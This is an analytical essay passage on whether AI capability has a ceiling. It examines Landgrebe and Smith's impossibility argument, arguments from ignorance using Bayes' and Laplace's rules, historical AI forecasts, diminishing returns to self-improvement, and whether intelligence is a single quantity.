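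Some experiments are also slow. To find out whether a drug prevents relapses for five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years. A better reasoner could choose more promising drugs, test many at once, or find an early sign in the blood that predicts a relapse. But confirming that the sign is reliable would still take at least one set of five-year results.

### Perfect chess and endless mathematics

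Every computer therefore has limits. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adds that intelligent machines are physical devices, so they must obey the laws of physics. But these limits apply to people too, and most of them are far above human ability. A machine could be a much better mathematician, programmer or planner than any person without solving the halting problem or finding a fast method for every NP-hard problem.

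A reasoning machine can run short of information long before it reaches the theoretical limits of computation. If the estimates for weather are right, even a perfect forecaster would extend today's forecasts by only about five days. In medicine, the time it takes to run trials may slow progress well before those limits do.

There is a limit to how well chess can be played, because the rules fix the best possible result from every position. In principle, a computer could work backwards from all the final positions and label each earlier one a win, a loss or a draw. No player could guarantee a better result than one who always preserved the best result available. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues reached this limit for draughts in 2007, when they proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. No machine, however intelligent, can beat a player that follows their solution.

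Nobody has done this for chess, but the best programs seem to be close to perfect play. Organisers of computer tournaments start games from deliberately unbalanced positions because the top programs would otherwise draw nearly all of them. These programs are rated roughly 700 points above the best human players, who could therefore expect to score less than two points in 100 games against them. Ratings for programs and people are not strictly comparable, but perfect play is clearly well above the human level.

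Mathematics has no perfect score of this kind. Whenever a formal system leaves a statement undecided, mathematicians can add it or its negation as a new axiom and prove more. Nobody knows of a bound on how good a system could become at finding useful theorems, or at science and engineering as a whole, though some tasks within these fields do have bounds. For example, thermodynamics limits the efficiency of any heat engine.

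### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, place the ceiling much lower. They argue that a machine with general intelligence equal to a person's is mathematically impossible. Their argument has three main steps:

1. The only way to build such a machine is to reproduce the workings of the human mind and brain in software.
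2. This requires a mathematical model that predicts how they behave.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can obtain such a model of a complex system.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) support the third step with the idea of a non-ergodic process, in which an average over many cases does not describe what happens in one case over time. In one example, a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all outcomes, the money grows by 5 percent per round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5 percent per round. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are also non-ergodic, so future situations will differ from the training data, and a low training error does not guarantee a low error in those situations.

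Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical and that a complex system's behaviour could be computable if someone knew its equations and starting state. But they claim that nobody can obtain them for a brain of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He points out that "no known method" is different from "no possible method". Landgrebe and Smith need to show the second, but their evidence mostly supports the first. To rule out future mathematics, they appeal to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. They offer nothing comparable to the halting proof, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a tester exists.

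Rapaport also rejects the first two steps. A machine does not have to copy a brain to be intelligent, and it does not need perfect predictions. People drive with a very incomplete picture of the road, so a self-driving car could be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than they do. Weather forecasting supports his point, since the atmosphere is a complex system and imperfect models of it give useful forecasts more than a week ahead.

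Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, but deny that they can ever amount to general intelligence. They write that intelligence is the ability to respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, and that people have this ability. But people also learn from a limited past in a changing world. If a physical brain can cope without a complete model of its surroundings, then intelligence does not require one.

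Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that are constantly renewed with unseen data, because they cannot cope with sequences absent from their training. They cite the failures in Apple's puzzle study, but later models overcame some of them. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games and the new proofs of 2026 also count against the prediction, although games and proofs have fixed rules, unlike everyday life. Landgrebe and Smith are right that good results on past data do not guarantee good results when circumstances change. This is a strong reason to keep testing a system after its release, but it does not show that the system must fail.

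## What the absence of a known limit shows

Landgrebe and Smith did not prove that machines must fall short of human intelligence, but their failure to prove a limit does not show that there is none. Yet the last step of the argument from past success is that learned systems have no comparable limit because nobody knows of one. Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy.

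### Ghosts and side effects

Some arguments of this form are sensible. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. The drug argument is reasonable if doctors have looked for harm in thousands of patients, but worthless if nobody has tested the drug. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) had concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

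In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) works out when finding nothing counts as evidence. If a man looks for bear tracks in the snow around his cabin and sees none, he has some reason to think that no bear has visited. This holds only if he has looked and if tracks are more likely after a visit than without one. If he is staying with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, the lack of tracks is not evidence that no bear has visited.

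Absence from a record is much stronger evidence when the record is complete. A railway timetable lists every stop, so if it does not list Hatfield for a train, the train does not stop there. Nobody has a complete list of the limits of learned systems. Theorists have proved some and are still proving new ones.

### A near ceiling and a distant one

Bayes' rule shows how far a fruitless search should change someone's mind. Let h be the probability of a ceiling before the search, and d the chance that the search would find the ceiling if it existed. If the search never reports a ceiling that isn't there, the probability of a ceiling after finding nothing is

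h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h).

Suppose h = 0.5, so that of 200 possible worlds, 100 have a ceiling just above today's best models and 100 have no ceiling. If tests would reveal such a ceiling 90 percent of the time, they find nothing in 10 of the worlds with a ceiling and in all 100 without one. When tests find nothing, the probability of a ceiling is therefore 10/110, or about 9 percent.

Now suppose that any ceiling would be far above today's models, so that current tests would detect it only 5 percent of the time. The tests would find no ceiling in 95 of the 100 worlds that have one and in all 100 worlds that don't. The probability that a ceiling exists, given that the tests found none, is therefore 95/195, or about 49 percent.

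| | Near ceiling | Distant ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before the search | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that tests would reveal it | 90% | 5% |
| Probability after finding nothing | 9% | 49% |

The detection rates are illustrative, but a large gap between them is realistic. Developers train a stronger model every few months and measure it in many ways, so they would probably notice if improvement stopped. But they can't test a model that would take a thousand times as much computing as anyone has bought. More tests on current models do not help much, since they would all tend to miss a limit that appears only at that scale.

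Outsiders should be less confident than developers that no ceiling is near. Companies rarely publish their loss curves, and a company whose loss had stopped improving would have little reason to announce it. If the public would learn of a near ceiling only 60 percent of the time, hearing nothing lowers its probability to 29 percent for outsiders, compared with 9 percent for developers.

Tests can also indicate a ceiling where none exists. OpenAI's pretraining loss, for example, barely moved for almost three years, then fell quickly in 2026. If tests make this mistake in 30 of the 100 worlds without a ceiling, the chance that a ceiling exists after tests find none rises from 9 percent to 12.5 percent, because tests then find nothing in only 70 of those worlds.

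### Twenty fallen barriers

The record of past successes supports a different calculation. Suppose sceptics have named 20 tasks that they expected learned systems to keep failing, and all 20 barriers have fallen. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for such cases. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

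(s + 1) / (n + 2).

After 20 successes in 20 trials, this is 21/22, or about 95 percent. If the next barrier falls too, the probability for the one after that is 22/23, and so on. The chance that the next 20 all fall is therefore

21/22 × 22/23 × … × 40/41 = 21/41,

or about 51 percent, since everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels.

| Further barriers | Chance that all of them fall |
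| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| Every future barrier | 0 |

On these assumptions, an unbroken run of successes, however long, has only slightly better than even odds of continuing for as long again. A perfect record is therefore good evidence that the next few barriers can be overcome, but poor evidence that all of them can.

The zero in the last row comes from Laplace's starting assumption, which spreads belief evenly over all possible success rates and so gives no weight to a rate of exactly 100 percent. Someone who began with a 10 percent belief that every barrier must fall, and spread the other 90 percent evenly, would raise that 10 percent to 70 percent after 20 successes. But this belief has to be limited to a narrower class of tasks, such as those people can do, because the halting problem is a barrier that cannot fall.

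The rule also assumes that every barrier has the same chance of being overcome. The chances probably differ, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. If the remaining problems are harder, 95 percent is too high even for the next barrier. A new method that makes many tasks easier at once would raise that chance.

Which barriers people count can matter even more. A list of famous predictions that failed, such as the earlier table of reasoning tests, leaves out the predictions that have held up. Learned systems still need far more data than people, most still cannot learn permanently from their users, and tiny changes to a photograph can still fool them. Suppose a barrier counts as a success if it falls within ten years of becoming well known, and as a failure otherwise. If these three failures are added to the 20 successes, Laplace's rule lowers the chance that the next barrier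 falls within ten years only to 84 percent, but it lowers the chance that the next 20 all do from 51 to 8 percent.

The usual lists also favour tasks with a clear score. A benchmark needs answers that someone can mark, and such answers also make the skill easier to train. Good judgement seldom appears on these lists because it is hard to tell when a system has achieved it. A sceptic can bias the count the other way by listing only what still fails, or by replacing each solved test with a harder one and calling it the same barrier.

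### Simon's forecast

In 1957 nobody knew of a limit on symbolic programs either. On 14 November of that year, Herbert Simon told a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". He expected their abilities to grow until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

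He predicted that within ten years a computer would become chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics found beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A year later, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that the theorem and the music would need "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Dreyfus reports that their chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.

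Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, reviewed early forecasts and collected several explanations for this optimism. Some researchers believed that all intelligent behaviour rests on a few great principles, which they could isolate in chess and then apply elsewhere. Others expected to find out how people think within years.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman made the argument from ignorance explicitly in 1963. They saw no reason to think that machines would never reach human intelligence, because no evidence, argument or theorem had revealed "an insurmountable hurdle". Dreyfus answered with a parody in which a fifteenth-century alchemist says the same about turning lead into gold.

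Feigenbaum and Feldman were right that nobody had found such a hurdle, and most of the limits that symbolic AI later met came from the amount of computation required, which cheaper computing could make more manageable. But their observation did not predict the next thirty years well. The programs of the time worked on small problems, where exponential growth does little harm, so they were likely to succeed whether or not the method would work on large ones. Similarly, current tests would probably miss a limit that lies far beyond the problems they include.

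### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, had seen the same thing happen in that field. Early translation programs quickly solved a large number of problems, but these were the simplest ones. This progress led many researchers to feel that a working system was close.

*What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) quotes Bar-Hillel's more general warning that people who get a computer to do something new tend to think the rest is only a matter of technical skill. Bar-Hillel thought the step from nothing to a little was much smaller than the step from a little to doing the job well. The mistake he described became known as the first-step fallacy.

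Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous, because calling something a first step requires a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind lead to the goal. In 1965 he had joked that, by his opponents' definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

His example in 1972 was a program by Ross Quillian that stored the meanings of 50 to 60 words. Marvin Minsky estimated that it held a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need about a million. He admitted that such programs would "bog down inexorably" as their stores of information grew. In this case, the researchers had some evidence that the next steps would be harder. Cyc later reached a million hand-written entries without becoming generally intelligent.

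Early success is still some evidence that a method is sound. Suppose that a method is equally likely to be sound or a dead end, that a sound method passes every stage, and that a dead end has an independent 80 percent chance of passing each one. Passing the first stage raises the probability that the method is sound from 50 percent to only 56 percent, but passing ten stages raises it to about 90 percent.

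The record of neural networks is more like the ten stages. They have moved from handwritten digits to photographs, Go, ordinary language and open problems in mathematics, and developers reached many of these with similar training methods. Learned systems have also repeatedly gone from doing a task a little to doing it well, the step Bar-Hillel considered hard, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. On freelance projects, they are still closer to doing a little of the job than to doing it well.

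The tree comparison is therefore unfair to neural networks as they stand in 2026. We know where a tree ends, and climbing higher only makes a climber better at climbing. But even passing ten stages is evidence only against a limit that would have appeared during those stages, because a method with a limit beyond the tenth stage would also have passed all ten.

### The mirror error

Sceptics can misuse the same ignorance by claiming that a limit is close when nobody knows where it is. Paul Armer, a computing researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote in 1963 that even if machines had an upper bound, there was no evidence that the machines of the day were near it. Dreyfus quoted him and replied that the boundary was near, citing several years of slow progress.

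*What Computers Can't Do* contains a clear example of the error. Dreyfus argued that a problem-solver must pick out what is essential before it can search, and wrote that "no one has even tried to suggest" how a machine could do this or learn to. Even if this was true, it only described what researchers had tried by 1972. AlphaGo's policy network later learned from examples which few Go moves were worth considering.

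Similar guesses followed. Minsky and Papert expected research on networks with more layers to be sterile, Marcus thought that language models would never learn to multiply, and Apple's researchers suggested that reasoning models might face fundamental barriers. Each guess was based on a real failure or theorem, but mistakenly extended it from a particular design to its successors.

Bayes' rule can account for both errors at once. Suppose a near ceiling, a distant ceiling and no ceiling start out equally likely, with the same detection rates as before. After tests find nothing, the probabilities are about 5 percent for a near ceiling, 46 percent for a distant one and 49 percent for none. A ceiling is still slightly more likely than not, but if there is one, it is probably far away. Someone who believes in a ceiling on general grounds therefore has no reason to expect it in the next generation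 of models.

Better evidence that models are close to a limit would be a proof that the design in use has such a limit, or a finding that several independent ways of improving models had all stopped producing gains even as developers spent more on each.

### Diminishing returns

In 1965 Dreyfus asked whether AI researchers were like a man up a tree or like travellers nearing the speed of light, who find each gain in speed harder than the last. Two essays from September 2026 argue that progress in AI gets harder in this way.

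In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI that then improves its successor even faster, has not led to runaway acceleration. He also argues that progress needs exponentially more resources and that new ideas get harder to find. He estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

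In a simple model, every gain in capability produces a further gain k times as large through better research. An initial gain of 1 therefore leads to a total gain of 1 + k + k² + …, which grows without limit if k is 1 or more. If the loop is five times too weak to reach that threshold, k is 0.2 and the total is 1.25; if it is ten times too weak, k is 0.1 and the total is about 1.11. In these cases, self-improvement would add 11 to 25 percent to each gain that people produced by other means before fading.

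Even a self-sustaining loop may not lead to an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first generation of AI took 12 months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 24 months. If training and testing were slow enough that every generation took at least a month, this would be impossible, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

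Mukunda (2026) argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that factors outside the machine slow progress. People use intelligence first where feedback is quick and clear, as in mathematics and coding, so the remaining problems are those where intelligence helps less. Testing a cancer treatment, for instance, can take years however clever the researcher. Mukunda cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

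He also invokes Amdahl's law. If a process has a part p that one can speed up by a factor of s, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose thinking takes 80 percent of the time in a research project and experiments take the other 20 percent. Making the thinking ten times faster would make the project about 3.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times faster.

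The argument about speed is sound, but Mukunda's historical examples are weaker. He notes that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. But budget share does not measure how much intelligence contributed, and designing those plants required a great deal of intelligence. In his account, the Wright brothers beat a better-funded rival partly by testing as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which shows that a good researcher can also find faster ways to get feedback.

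Neither essay establishes a ceiling, because progress can continue without limit even as returns diminish. The gains from successive steps could shrink as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … or as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ….

| Steps | Total for 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | Total for 1, 1/2, 1/4, … |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 2.00 |

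The left-hand total eventually passes any number, while the right-hand one never exceeds 2. The two are identical after two steps, and after three, someone with noisy measurements could hardly tell them apart. The left-hand pattern is still discouraging in practice, because the total after a million steps is less than twice the total after a thousand. As with the scaling laws, the money may run out long before the gains stop.

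Progress can be rapid even when returns are falling, as it was with computer chips. Each doubling of chip density took more researchers than the last, but companies hired them, and density kept doubling for decades. AI might follow the same pattern, except that the researchers could increasingly be copies of a program. *Lossy self-improvement* questions whether copies would help that much, since adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition and waste.

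The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve over a few years, and a distant limit would be compatible with either fast or slow progress. Naam expects AI to advance extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that current models lack basic ways of learning that they would need in many jobs. METR (2026) presents a paper of economic models of self-improvement, which its researchers helped to write, as a way to find out whether to expect an acceleration.

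### Is there one thing to be unlimited?

The claim that intelligence has no limit assumes that it is a quantity, like length. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) disputes this assumption with an argument from the psychologist Joel Michell. Amounts of a quantity can be put in order and added together. For example, a two-metre plank is as long as two one-metre planks end to end. Nobody has shown that amounts of intelligence add up in this way.

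IQ scores measure how far a person is from the average of a reference group, so someone with a score of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. Brock compares them to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Altman, in his logarithm, and Aschenbrenner, in comparing GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", both treat the steps of a ranking as equal amounts.

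The best-known defence of a single scale comes from Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He inferred that the tests share a common factor. AI models show a similar pattern, which makes capability indexes useful. But a correlation between tests does not mean that their scores can be added like lengths. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work.

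Brock's objection applies equally to the claim that "intelligence" will grow without limit and to the claim that it will stop growing. It does not affect claims about particular abilities. The number of swaps a model can track, its error rate on a fixed task and the cost of a correct answer are ordinary quantities, so it makes sense to ask whether each has a bound. An error rate, for example, cannot fall below zero.
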